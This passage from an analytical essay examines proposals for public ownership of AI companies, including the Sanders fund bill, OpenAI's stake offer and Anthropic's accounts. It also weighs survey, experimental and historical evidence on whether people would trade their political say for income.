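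Fortune (2026) mistakenly wrote in early June, before Sanders published the bill's text, that the fund would give "ordinary Americans voting rights". Sanders had already written in his *New York Times* article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, that the federal government would hold the votes. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, also reads the text as giving the commission all voting rights.

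Sanders says the future of AI must be decided by "workers, parents, teachers, artists, scientists, communities and the American people". Under his bill, these people would elect a president and senators, who would choose the commissioners who vote the shares. In a working democracy, this would give citizens real influence over an AI company, and half the votes would at least let the commission block shareholder resolutions. But if citizens had exchanged their political agency for transfers, they would have no influence through the commission, because that influence depends on their power to elect the government.

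The bill's prospects are poor. The Senate referred it to the Finance Committee the day Sanders introduced it (BillTrack50, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026), and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It lapses if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and someone would then have to reintroduce it.

OpenAI wants a smaller and voluntary version. In April it proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* reports that the fund could pay its returns directly to citizens. In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5% of its shares, and that other AI companies might give up similar stakes. Nobody had settled who would run the fund or what voting rights the shares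 would carry, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). President Trump had confirmed the talks in June and said that such a deal "could be a beautiful thing", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026).

The shares could go into "Trump accounts", the investment accounts that the government has begun opening for children. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* mentions this option and adds that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The accounts would bring OpenAI's offer closer to universal basic capital, but the terms would still determine whether the owners could vote.

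Anthropic's plan also centres on personal accounts. Its economic policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposes extending the children's accounts to all working-age adults and allowing the accounts to hold equity in AI companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that they can currently hold only index funds. The purpose is to give people a share of the gains from growth, but the proposal does not specify who would vote the shares.

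Anthropic lists further options for a future of unprecedented unemployment but does not yet advocate any of them. They include a basic income, AI sovereign wealth funds and "digital dividends" funded by taxes on the digital sector. A tax-funded dividend would give people money without any ownership. Sanders overstates Anthropic's position by citing the company as having proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Anthropic had published that idea in a collection of outside proposals, which it said did not necessarily represent its own views.

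Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has made the proposal that comes closest to giving citizens the votes. He told NOTUS that the government should take half of the AI companies' equity and distribute it to American citizens (*Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*).

| Proposal | Who gets the money | Who gets the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | The public, through payments and services | Seven appointed commissioners |
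| OpenAI's fund and 5% offer | Citizens, through the fund | Undecided |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | Account holders | Not specified |
| Anthropic's "digital dividends" | The public, in a form still to be settled | Nobody, since no shares change hands |
| Bannon's remark | Citizens | Citizens, if the shares carry votes |

State ownership also creates a conflict of interest. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that a government with a stake in AI companies might hesitate to enforce safety rules that would lower the value of its investment. Citizens could face the same conflict, since someone whose income depends on AI profits has a reason to vote for whatever raises them, even if she would otherwise want the companies to slow down.

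### How much the stakes would pay

The sums are far smaller than the $150,000 in the exchange. Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the first payments could be more than $1,000 a person. A 5% payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans if none of it goes to services.

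OpenAI's offer is worth much less. At the company's valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake is worth about $42.6 billion. A fund that paid out 5% of that each year would distribute $2.1 billion, or about $6 a person.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because its figure covers one company and Sanders's covers the whole industry. If every company in Sanders's estimate gave up 5% of its stock, the fund would hold about $700 billion and could pay each person around $100 a year. That is a tenth of what the Sanders bill would pay, because the stake is a tenth of the size.

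A fund that paid every American $150,000 a year at the same rate would need about $3 million in assets per person, or roughly $1,000 trillion in total, nearly 150 times the size of the Sanders fund. AI would have to make the economy enormously richer before any of these schemes could finance the exchange, so for now they are better seen as arguments about who should own AI companies than as offers of compensation.

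A fund that pays out 5% a year may also have to sell voting shares to raise the money, because fast-growing companies often pay little or nothing in dividends. If the commission funded the whole payout by selling 5% of its shares each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. Citizens would still receive their payments, but their commission would lose its power to block decisions.

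### Altman's move towards ownership

Sam Altman of OpenAI used to favour a basic income. His earlier plan would have taxed large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and used the proceeds for regular payments. Gardels reports in *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around* that Altman has since moved towards what he calls "universal basic wealth". Altman said he would want "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", so that he felt he was participating in something that would grow in value.

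That describes the financial side of ownership. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the earlier plan already collected its tax in shares. Altman has also talked about control. In an August 2026 interview that SiliconANGLE reported, he warned against a future in which only a handful of companies or people have any say over AI, and said the right approach is "for people to deeply control the future". Axios quotes him as writing that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".

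These remarks are consistent if citizens share the wealth as owners and exercise control as voters. In that case, it might not matter much whether their shares carried votes. But this depends on elections continuing to influence governments, and governments continuing to influence AI companies. If either influence ends, people with non-voting shares are in the same position as people with a basic income.

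Gardels, who edits the magazine *Noema*, describes a plan from a brainstorming session with Silicon Valley executives that ties ownership to elections in another way. Large public companies would contribute 2% of their value in shares to a national fund each year, and adults who actively vote in elections would receive an account that tracks the stock market. The plan would reward people for voting in elections that, under the exchange, change nothing, and it would give them no say in the companies.

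Proposals outside the United States have also focused on money. In August the British MP Liam Byrne called for a permanent public fund that would take part of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helps AI companies create private value. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) presents the fund as a way to win public support for AI by sharing the wealth.

### Sharing the returns and leaving decisions to founders

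Some people would separate the money from the votes. The Chinese think tank Pangoal describes such an arrangement in Yicai's *分配成为决定AI社会走向的关键* (roughly, "Distribution becomes the key to where AI society goes", 2026). Outstanding entrepreneurs would keep the right to make decisions, because few people can match their ability to allocate capital and develop new products. The law would cap their personal earnings, and anything above the cap would go automatically into a public wealth fund.

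Welfarists can estimate how much citizens would have to value a say in the companies for it to justify slower growth. Suppose that companies grow 7% a year under founders' control, but would grow only 5% if citizens could outvote the founders. After thirty years, the founder-controlled companies would be about 76% larger and could pay out about 76% more income. If well-being is the logarithm of income, that difference is worth about 0.57 units of well-being, so citizens would be better off under founders' control unless a say in the companies was worth more than that to them.

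The two-point gap is invented, and a real one could run in the opposite direction. Investors value the power to dismiss a chief executive because founders also make mistakes, and a founder whom nobody can remove may stay long after they stop running the company well. The cap on earnings might also weaken the founders' motivation, though people who already have billions may care more about running the company than about getting richer.

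The argument from ability also covers only some decisions. Richard Arneson's climbers knew the safest way down the mountain, but that skill did not qualify them to decide where everyone should live at the bottom. Similarly, a founder may be better than any electorate at judging which chip to buy or which product will sell. But decisions about how quickly to replace a country's teachers with machines, or whether to supply its army, depend on what people want as well as on business judgment.

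A company could divide the decisions accordingly. Founders would run the business, and citizens would hold shares with the right to veto a short list of choices, much like the veto rights that Trammell and Ho mention for small shareholders. This would keep most of the efficiency hoped for in the Yicai essay. The list would be hard to write, because a founder could present almost anything as an ordinary business decision.

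Pangoal's researchers review the separation as one of six mechanisms but do not rely on it in their own plan, which combines free basic services, a cash dividend for every citizen and a fund of AI assets that all citizens own together. They say common ownership would secure participation as well as lasting payments. But in their plan the fund's role is to pay the dividend, and they do not explain how citizens would take part in running it.

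They also accept that money cannot make up for losses of identity, dignity, belonging and the right to be heard. They suggest honouring the occupations that machines replace, rebuilding communities that lose their industries, and bringing people whose lives AI has changed back into the process that decides their future. This last proposal is hard to reconcile with leaving the decisions to founders, since people who can speak but never change a decision still have no political agency.

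## Whether people would trade their say for income, and what their consent would settle

Several research teams have tried to estimate how much income people would want in return for giving up elections. Welfarists need this figure to judge whether $150,000 a year is enough. But people's willingness to accept a sum does not show that they are better off without elections, or that they have the right to give them up for those who refuse.

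### The price of elections

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States in late 2021 and early 2022. In a conjoint experiment, each person saw seven pairs of invented societies, chose one from each pair and rated both out of 10. The societies varied at random in whether they had free elections, the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, public health care, and whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead.

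To estimate the rise in income that would make up for losing elections, the researchers divided how much elections added to a society's rating by how much extra income added. The rise came to 168% of average national income in Brazil, 236% in France and 219% in the United States. The French did not treat elections as uniquely valuable, since they wanted almost as much (200%) to give up public health care.

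In spring 2025 the same team ran a similar experiment in eight countries, with a much wider range of incomes and with public safety as an extra feature. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026), in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, estimated a separate price for each respondent:

| Country | Median price of elections (% of average national income) | Range for the middle half of respondents |
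|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 170 | 152–190 |
| United States | 119 | 91–151 |
| Mexico | 90 | 79–103 |
| South Africa | 80 | 65–101 |
| Philippines | 67 | 53–92 |
| India (urban) | 46 | 27–76 |
| Singapore | 41 | 34–50 |
| China (urban) | 27 | 19–36 |

Under the exchange, a citizen's income rises by $100,000 a year, which is 139% of $72,000, the average US income that the researchers used in both experiments. A typical American would therefore reject the exchange if the earlier estimate of 219% is right, and accept it if the later estimate of 119% is right.

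It is hard to say which estimate is better. Elections made Americans more than 50 percentage points likelier to choose a society in the first experiment, but only about 25 points likelier in the second. American opinion may have shifted between the experiments, or the larger income differences and the new safety feature may have given people more to weigh against elections. The first estimate also extrapolates far beyond the incomes shown in that experiment, none of which exceeded 1.25 times the national average.

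Both estimates are probably too low for people who already have a comfortable income, because they treat each extra dollar as worth the same. In the 2026 data, ratings hardly rose between 2 and 2.5 times the average income. Raising income from the lowest levels to middling ones made people about 40 points likelier to choose a society, but raising it from middling levels to the highest added only about 20. Elections added about 25 points for Americans and 49 for Argentines. For someone on a middling income, even the largest income in the experiment might not have made up for losing elections. This resembles the welfarist formula in which the benefits of money level off and no income compensates for a large enough loss.

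The price also rose with income. When respondents chose between societies where they would have below-average incomes, those in most countries would give up elections for 20% to 50% of the average national income. When the incomes were above average, they wanted 50% to 100%. Adserà and colleagues found that elections mattered about equally to both groups, but extra money mattered less to those who would already have plenty. This fits the contrast between the farmer on $2,000 a year and the office worker on $50,000. Buying people's say would therefore cost more after AI had made them rich than before.

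Other features of the surveys inflate the income people would seem to demand for this exchange. Respondents had no guarantee that a government without elections would keep paying them or respect their private liberties, whereas the exchange considered here guarantees both. Adserà and colleagues think their figures mostly reflect how much people value elections for their own sake, since the experiment varied health care and other benefits separately. But they accept that people may have seen elections as a way to protect those benefits over time.

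Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025), in *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, ran a conjoint experiment in six countries, including Egypt, India, Italy, Japan and the United States. Most people preferred a country with free elections to a richer one without them. Safety was the exception, since respondents generally chose a very safe country without elections over a very dangerous one with them. A ruler who promised protection from AI-enabled crime might therefore persuade more people to give up elections than one who offered only money.

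Chu and colleagues also found little difference between countries, whereas in the eight-country study the respondent's country accounted for over half of the explained variation in how much people valued elections. The two teams offered people different choices, so there may be no single amount of income for which people worldwide would trade their say.

### What voters tolerate from politicians

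People who would demand a large sum to give up elections may still vote for politicians who weaken them. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) showed a national sample of Americans pairs of invented candidates, some of whom held positions that violated democratic principles, such as restricting the press. An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote share by only about 11.7%. The loss was 3.5% in contests with realistic combinations of party and policy. Only about 13% of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over such a position if that meant voting for the other party. Respondents punished extramarital affairs and underpaid taxes more severely than undemocratic positions.

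A real election in Montana gave similar results. Many people had voted by post in a 2017 election for the US House of Representatives when, the day before polling day, one candidate assaulted a journalist. Graham and Svolik compared postal votes with election-day votes and found that the assault reduced the candidate's support in moderate precincts but not in strongly partisan ones.

This does not show that these voters would sell their say for little money. Adserà and colleagues point out that the candidates proposed fairly small violations, while the conjoint experiments were about ending free elections altogether. A voter can also support a candidate who attacks the press and still expect to be able to remove him later. But if people resist only the complete loss of elections, they could lose their say through a series of small steps without ever being asked to accept the whole exchange.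 Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken people's influence in much this way.

Material circumstances also seem to affect people's commitment to democratic principles. *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?* (2025) describes another conjoint experiment, in which Americans generally preferred the rule of law, political equality and free expression, but their preferences varied with economic well-being.

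### Paying to stay in charge

All these experiments except the Montana election used invented societies or candidates. In their 2014 paper *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz used decisions about real money to test whether people would pay to keep a decision in their own hands when keeping it earned them nothing extra.

They put participants in pairs. One person, the principal, had the right to choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it. More effort made success more likely but cost more. The principal could delegate this decision to her partner, but first she stated the least effort she would accept from him in return for giving up control. At exactly that level, keeping the decision and delegating it should have been equally attractive to her.

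Each option amounted to a lottery with known prizes and odds. The researchers later asked the principals how much cash each lottery was worth to them when no one had a decision to make. If the principals had cared only about money, they would have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, they valued the lottery from delegating about 17% more highly. They had therefore kept control even when delegating would have earned them somewhat more.

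This is good evidence that people value making decisions for its own sake, which a hypothetical survey cannot easily show. It is much weaker evidence of how much money a political say is worth. If a say were worth only 17% of income, the citizen on $50,000 would need $8,500 a year to compensate for losing it, and the exchange offers her $100,000. But the principals had sole control over one small decision, while a voter has a tiny share of control over very large ones. A political say might be worth less than the experiment suggests because control is shared, or more because the decisions are more important.

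### What Americans want from AI companies

Recent US polls directly about AI do not show how people would choose between money and control. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults from 18 to 29 June 2026 about a law like the Sanders bill, which would put half of AI companies' stock in a public fund. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 69% supported it, including 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. Support was 64% among other respondents, chosen at random, who saw a version that named Bernie Sanders.

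Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* quotes the version of the survey question that names Sanders. The question asks about making companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public" and mentions neither dividends nor votes. Respondents could have said yes because they wanted a cheque or because they wanted a say in the companies.

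Verasight reports that in the same survey, 49% wanted the US government to have the final say in disputes over AI safety, while 15% preferred the companies, and 81% thought the government should be able to block the release of a risky system. These people wanted public authority over AI without being offered money for it. But they weren't asked whether they would still want the government to have that authority if they could not vote it out.

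*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Both Democrats and Republicans wanted the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. However, AI came last among thirteen issues that voters said they cared about, so the preference may not be very strong. The poll was commissioned for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against.

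CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports on a much larger survey, which tested 79 economic policies after giving people short arguments for and against each one. Measures such as job retraining drew significantly more support than ideas about ownership and governance. CSAIP, which develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, put ownership and governance in a single category, so its summary doesn't show support for each separately either. A pollster could separate them by offering half the respondents shares with votes and the other half shares with larger dividends but no votes.

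### Buying prices and selling prices

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In a 1990 experiment, the economists Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for. The median answer was $7.12, while students without a mug would pay only $2.87. A third group chose between a mug and cash, and took the mug only if the cash was less than $3.12. The sellers and the choosers faced the same options, a mug or money, but the sellers already thought of the mug as theirs.

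The gap between selling and buying prices tends to be wider for things people don't normally trade. In a 2002 review of 45 studies, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found that selling prices averaged about seven times buying prices, and about ten times for public goods and other goods without a market. Some of the gap may come from confusion or bargaining habits. In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler eliminated the gap for mugs by carefully training people in the pricing procedure.

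But even a perfectly rational person would demand more money to give up something as important as a political say than she would pay to get it. Take the welfarist's logarithmic formula, with an income of $50,000 and a value of 2 for having a say. A citizen who has a say would need another $319,000 a year to give it up. If she had no say, she would pay at most $43,000 a year to get one, because she can't spend more than she has. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that this gap can be very large when money can't buy a close substitute. A political say has no close substitute if, as Robert Goodin's distinction suggests, income can only help people pursue other ends.

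The selling price is normally the right measure of a loss, because it would leave the person as well off as she was before. But using it assumes that she was entitled to what she lost. Someone born after the exchange has never had a say, so her selling price is relevant only if her society owes her a say. If it doesn't, the relevant figure is the smaller amount she would pay to get one. Economists can measure both prices, but they can't determine which applies without deciding who has a right to political power.

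Respondents in the conjoint experiments chose between two invented societies, which makes them more like the students choosing between a mug and cash than like the sellers. They might demand much more to give up elections they already have. Americans and Argentines may have thought partly as sellers anyway, since they already vote, while people in China, who have never chosen their national government in free elections, may have thought more like buyers. That could explain some of the low price in China without supposing that Chinese people care less about having a say. It can't explain the low price in India, where people have voted in competitive elections for generations.

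### The Black Hills

The Sioux nations have refused a large payment for the Black Hills of South Dakota for more than forty years. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States reserved land for them that included the hills, and agreed that nobody could take any of it without the signatures of three-quarters of adult Sioux men. Prospectors found gold there in 1874. Congress then threatened that unless the Sioux gave up the hills, it would cut off the food rations they had come to depend on. About 10% of the men signed, and Congress took the land anyway in 1877.

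In 1980, in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million for the Black Hills, plus interest since 1877, for a total of about $105 million. The tribes refused the money, saying the land was not for sale. It has stayed in government accounts, where it had grown to about $1.3 billion by 2011, and more recent press estimates go as high as $2 billion. Some of the tribes' reservations are among the poorest places in the country.

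The refusal is largely about the land itself, which the Lakota, the western Sioux, regard as sacred. It resembles the cases of lost homelands that Madock and Avner de Shalit discuss, and it is weak evidence of how much money people would accept to give up a vote. The Sioux also already have tribal governments, so taking the money would not mean giving up all political say.

Self-rule is still part of the dispute, though. Accepting the award would mean accepting that the United States could break a treaty with another nation and settle the matter by paying. A bill that Senator Bill Bradley introduced in 1985, with the support of many Sioux leaders, would have returned about 1.3 million acres of federal land and put it under the authority of a Sioux national council. Its supporters wanted both the land and the power to govern it.

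The case shows that poor people may turn down a large sum for a long time. But split among somewhat more than 100,000 tribal members, the $1.3 billion would come to a single payment of roughly $10,000 each, whereas the exchange pays $150,000 every year. The tribes also give up less than it seems by refusing, because the money keeps growing and they could still decide to take it.

Not all Sioux agree. In 2009 a group of tribal members sued to have the money paid out, and their lawyer said thousands of others had signed in support. Tribal governments opposed the suit. If those members had won, accepting the money could have weakened a claim that belonged equally to people who wanted to keep it.

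### Why everyone can agree to a bad deal

Suppose a buyer offers everyone in a town $15 for their vote. Each resident will be $1,000 worse off if the buyer gains control, and each vote has a 1% chance of deciding whether he does, which is about right for a town of 6,400 voters if all the others vote by tossing a coin. By selling, a resident adds 1% to the risk of losing $1,000, which costs her $10 on average, so she comes out $5 ahead. If all her neighbours are selling, her vote can't stop the buyer, and she might as well take the whole $15. So everybody sells, the buyer takes control, and everyone ends up $985 worse off.

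All the residents consented, and none was mistaken about her own vote, just as the voters in the welfarist calculation were not mistaken in selling theirs for a penny each. But the residents had no chance to decide whether the town should sell its votes.

The answer changes if the contract takes effect only when all 6,400 residents sign. Each signature then decides the outcome, and nobody who understands the offer will sign for less than $1,000. Unanimous consent on these terms would be good evidence that the deal benefits everyone. But one stubborn or greedy resident can block a deal that all the others want, or hold out for a fortune.

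How researchers ask the question therefore matters a lot. In 2007 a journalism class at New York University surveyed more than 3,000 of its undergraduates. Two-thirds said they would give up their vote in the next election for a year's tuition, and half said they would give up voting forever for $1 million. Most of those willing to sell also said voting was important. These answers are consistent if the students were thinking about one vote among millions. The conjoint experiments are closer to the exchange considered here, because they ask people to compare whole societies with and without elections.

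### Three rules for giving up a say

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described three ways the law can protect something a person is entitled to. Under a property rule, others can have it only if the owner agrees to sell. Under a liability rule, they can take it without her agreement if they pay a price that a court or other body sets. Under a rule of inalienability, she may not sell it at all. The law can apply all three rules to the same thing, such as a house. A neighbour has to buy it from the owner, but the government can take it for a road and pay what a court thinks it is worth, and the owner can't validly sell it while too drunk to understand the contract.

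If rulers imposed the exchange and paid everyone $150,000 a year, they would be applying a liability rule to people's political say. The Supreme Court protected the Sioux claim in the same way, although the treaty had set something closer to a property rule, allowing a sale only if three-quarters agreed. Liability rules are useful when bargaining with every owner would be impossible, as with the land for an airport. But they depend on someone impartial to set the price, and here the people taking power would control whoever set it. A flat payment would also be far too small for anyone like Jason Brennan's lifelong candidate, Bob.

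A property rule lets each person decide whether to sell, but in the town each resident decides sensibly and all of them lose. Calabresi and Melamed recognised this reason for inalienability, since they thought the law might forbid a sale that harmed people outside it. They also thought the law might protect people from choices they would later regret. US federal law already makes it a crime to pay someone for voting or to accept such a payment.

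Some philosophers would lift the ban on selling votes. In *Vote Markets* (2014), Christopher Freiman argues that a voluntary sale leaves both buyer and seller better off and gives people who care strongly about an election more influence over it than people who hardly care. Brennan has argued that it isn't wrong to take money for a vote if the voter would cast a good vote anyway. Politicians already win votes by promising voters financial benefits such as tax cuts.

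The economists Alessandra Casella, Aniol Llorente-Saguer and Thomas Palfrey examined how such a market might work in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2012). In the equilibrium they analysed, one voter always ends up with enough votes to decide alone, and in a large enough group people do worse on the whole than under ordinary majority voting. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl have proposed quadratic voting to prevent this. Under their system, the cost of votes rises with the square of the number bought, so if one vote costs $1, a hundred cost $10,000. In the town of 6,400, a majority of 3,201 votes would cost over $10 million, compared with about $48,000 at $15 each. A rich buyer could still get round this by paying other people to buy votes for him.

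Even a successful vote market would offer little support for exchanging political say for income. Freiman defends vote sales within a continuing democracy, where someone who sells her vote this year can use it at the next election, whereas under this exchange everybody gives up their say permanently.

### Selling other people's say

A majority might vote to accept the exchange on everyone's behalf. This avoids the problem of the $15 votes, because people would be deciding about the whole arrangement, but those who voted no would lose their say without agreeing to it. Adserà and colleagues used their data to simulate such a choice between a society with elections and one without. About three-quarters of respondents preferred elections when the two societies were otherwise identical. A majority turned against elections only once both personal and national income had risen by about 400% in Brazil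 and France, and about 500% in the United States. Even then, nearly half would have lost something they valued more than the money.

In ordinary majority decisions, such as those on taxes, the losing minority has had an equal say and can try again at the next election. A vote to trade political say for income would take away both. A welfarist could still approve if the majority gained more than the minority lost, but a vote count wouldn't show that, because it doesn't measure how much each person stands to gain or lose.

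Letting dissenters opt out of the sale doesn't solve the problem. If 60% of citizens sold their say and their votes simply lapsed, the other 40% would decide everything, and the sellers would be ruled by their neighbours instead of the buyer. If the buyer received the votes instead, he would have a permanent majority, and the dissenters' votes would never change anything.

People who are not yet born can't vote on the exchange. Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* that even if a man could give away his own liberty, he could not give away his children's, because it belongs to them. Parents make many irreversible choices for their children, such as which country to bring them up in, and a farmer on $2,000 a year might reasonably think that her children would rather have medicine than a vote. But that argument supports the exchange only while the children would otherwise be poor. Thomas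 Jefferson suggested to James Madison in 1789 that no generation could bind the next, and that every constitution should therefore expire after nineteen years. By that standard, a generation could trade away its own say for a limited period, but could not bind later generations to the trade.

Newfoundland agreed to something like such a lease. In 1933 it was a self-governing dominion of the British Empire and close to bankruptcy. Its legislature accepted a British financial rescue and agreed, without a referendum, to hand the government over to an appointed commission. Britain promised to restore self-government once the country could support itself and its people asked for it. When Newfoundlanders voted on their future in June 1948, only 14% wanted to keep the commission. About 45% chose to restore self-government and 41% to join Canada, which would also give them elected governments. Joining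 Canada won a second vote the following month with 52%.

By then the war had brought money and jobs, so voters were no longer choosing between the commission and ruin. They could reverse their legislature's decision only because Britain had kept its promise to ask them. If the exchange included a binding vote every nineteen years, each generation would have the same chance, but citizens would then still have an effective say over the most important decision.

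## Whether people live worse without a say when their income is secure

People can badly want something that doesn't make them happier. Americans may demand a large sum to give up elections, and participants in laboratory experiments will pay to make a decision themselves, but they might live just as well without either. Testing this requires comparing how people fare when they have more or less of a say.

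Procedural utility is the well-being people get from how a decision is made, apart from its outcome. Frey and Stutzer (2004) suggest in *Beyond Outcomes* that it can come from the institutions people live under, from activities they enjoy for their own sake, such as gambling, and from how others treat them. A right to vote might make a citizen feel included and taken seriously even in years when she doesn't use it. If that feeling contributes a lot to her well-being, the welfarist's *a*, the value of having a say, stays high even when the rulers govern well and the payments are secure.

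To measure procedural utility, a researcher has to vary how much say people have while holding their incomes and the decisions constant. Comparing democracies with autocracies doesn't hold these constant, because elections change policy and probably affect growth. The ideal experiment would randomly assign who gets a say in decisions that come out the same either way, then follow everyone for decades.

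### Village votes in Indonesia

An experiment in 49 Indonesian villages came close to meeting the first two conditions. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, changed how villages chose projects to propose for funding from a national development programme. Each village proposed one general project and another that only women chose. Normally representatives chose the projects at village meetings, which about 48 people attended in a village of 2,200. Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to hold a direct vote instead, on projects that their hamlets had nominated in the usual way. On average 807 people voted, or 79% of those eligible.

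Voting hardly changed what kind of general project the villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 59% of the choices in the voting villages and 61% in the others. But in the voting villages, the share of villagers who said the chosen project matched their wishes at least somewhat was 21 percentage points higher. Satisfaction with the whole programme was 13 points higher, and villagers were 16 points more likely to say they would contribute their labour.

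The votes might have picked better projects in ways that these broad types conceal. They did move some projects, for example towards hamlets nearer the centre of the village. So Olken controlled for whether a project was in the respondent's own hamlet, what type it was and whether she had wanted that type. Most of the gain remained. On a scale from 0 to 1, voting raised satisfaction with the programme by 0.103 without these controls and by 0.087 with all of them. The pattern for the women's project also suggests that voting itself raised satisfaction, since only women could vote on it and only they became clearly more satisfied with it.

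Because Olken assigned the votes at random, this is the best evidence that taking part pleases people in itself. But he measured satisfaction with a development programme, not with life, and villagers' opinions of their village head and president did not change. He also surveyed them soon after the vote, before anyone had built anything, so the pleasure may have worn off. The vote gave some villagers a larger say, but the other villages still had open meetings and representatives whom the hamlets had chosen, so nobody lost their say altogether.

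The result also poses a problem for anyone who cites it against the exchange, because if people enjoy voting even when the decision would have been much the same without them, rulers could easily provide some of that enjoyment by continuing to hold elections that change nothing. But the villagers' votes did count, and Olken's experiment can't show whether they would have been as pleased with a vote they knew had no effect.

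### Swiss citizens and their foreign neighbours

All Swiss citizens can vote in referendums, but some of the country's 26 cantons, which are like states, make it easier than others to force one. Frey and Stutzer (2000), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, found that people were more satisfied with their lives in cantons with stronger direct democracy. They thought this was partly because policy there came closer to what voters wanted and partly because people valued taking part.

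Comparing citizens with foreigners helps to separate these explanations. Foreigners live with a canton's policies but can't vote on them, so if only the policies mattered, they should gain from direct democracy as much as citizens do. In their later paper, Frey and Stutzer used a survey from 1992 to 1994 in which more than 6,000 residents rated their satisfaction with life out of 10. In cantons where citizens had weak rights to take part, they were 0.55 points more satisfied than foreigners. Where those rights were strong, the gap was 0.80 points. Frey and Stutzer attribute the extra 0.25 points to procedural utility. After controlling for income, health, age and other factors, they estimated that about two-thirds of the benefit of direct democracy came from the process and one-third from its results.

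They also compared citizens of Basel-Landschaft, the canton with the strongest rights, with citizens of Geneva, which had the weakest. Procedural utility made people in Basel-Landschaft about 9.1 percentage points more likely to be completely satisfied with their lives. Moving from the lowest income bracket (under 2,000 francs a month) to the highest (over 5,000) raised that likelihood by only 6.5 points.

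These figures allow a very rough estimate of a compensating income. If multiplying income by 2.5 raises the chance of complete satisfaction by 6.5 points, and each further multiplication by 2.5 does the same, as the logarithmic formula implies, then matching the 9.1 points takes about 3.6 times the original income. A citizen on $50,000 would need about $180,000 to make up for moving from the strongest to the weakest referendum rights, and she would still be able to vote in ordinary elections. By this estimate, the $150,000 in the exchange is too little.

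Other researchers doubt that the effect exists. Geneva is French-speaking and Basel-Landschaft is German-speaking, and the German-speaking cantons generally have more direct democracy. *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) used newer data from the Swiss Household Panel and controlled for language and religion. After accounting for language, it found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction, either overall or within the language groups. Frey and Stutzer had also controlled for each canton's language and still found an effect, so the result seems to depend on the data and on how researchers handle culture.

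The political scientist Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo that the effect of direct democracy on happiness also disappears in her own analysis when she controls for people's satisfaction with democracy. She thinks direct democracy probably makes people happier with their political system but does little for their personal lives. This objection is less damaging, because if referendums make people happier by making them more content with how their country is run, controlling for that contentment hides the effect she is looking for.

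Language is a less likely explanation for the difference between citizens and foreigners, since both live in the same cantons. But the comparison depends on policies treating both groups alike. Voters can use direct democracy against people who have no vote, and until 2003 some Swiss municipalities decided individual citizenship applications at the ballot box. So a wider gap in satisfaction might reflect worse treatment of foreigners rather than citizens' pleasure in taking part.

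Frey and Stutzer also found that satisfaction correlated with the right to take part, not with turnout. This suggests that Amy, the dog groomer who never votes, could benefit from a right she doesn't use. However, they measured turnout only as an average for each canton, so they can't tell whether the people who didn't vote benefited.

### Self-government and suicide in British Columbia

Some evidence about self-government comes from First Nations, the indigenous peoples of Canada south of the Arctic. In British Columbia between 1987 and 1992, the yearly suicide rate for First Nations people aged 15 to 24 was 108 per 100,000, compared with 24 for all young people in the province. But the psychologists Chandler and Lalonde found that more than half of the province's nearly 200 First Nations communities had no youth suicides in those years.

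In 1998 they published a study of what set these communities apart. They proposed that young people are safer where their community maintains ties to its past and has some control over its future. They recorded whether each community had made early claims to its traditional lands, had won a degree of self-government, ran its own schools, health services, and police and fire services, and had a building for cultural activities. Each of these six factors was associated with a lower youth suicide rate. The rate was 137.5 per 100,000 in communities with none of the six, while no young person had died by suicide in communities with all of them.

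Self-government made the largest difference. The rate was 18.2 in communities that had it and 121.0 in those that did not. These rates are less reliable than they look because only about 2,200 young people lived in the self-governing communities. A rate of 18.2 among them means two deaths over five years, compared with about thirteen at the rate elsewhere. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if each death were a separate event, but suicides cluster in particular places, so a few communities could account for much of the difference.

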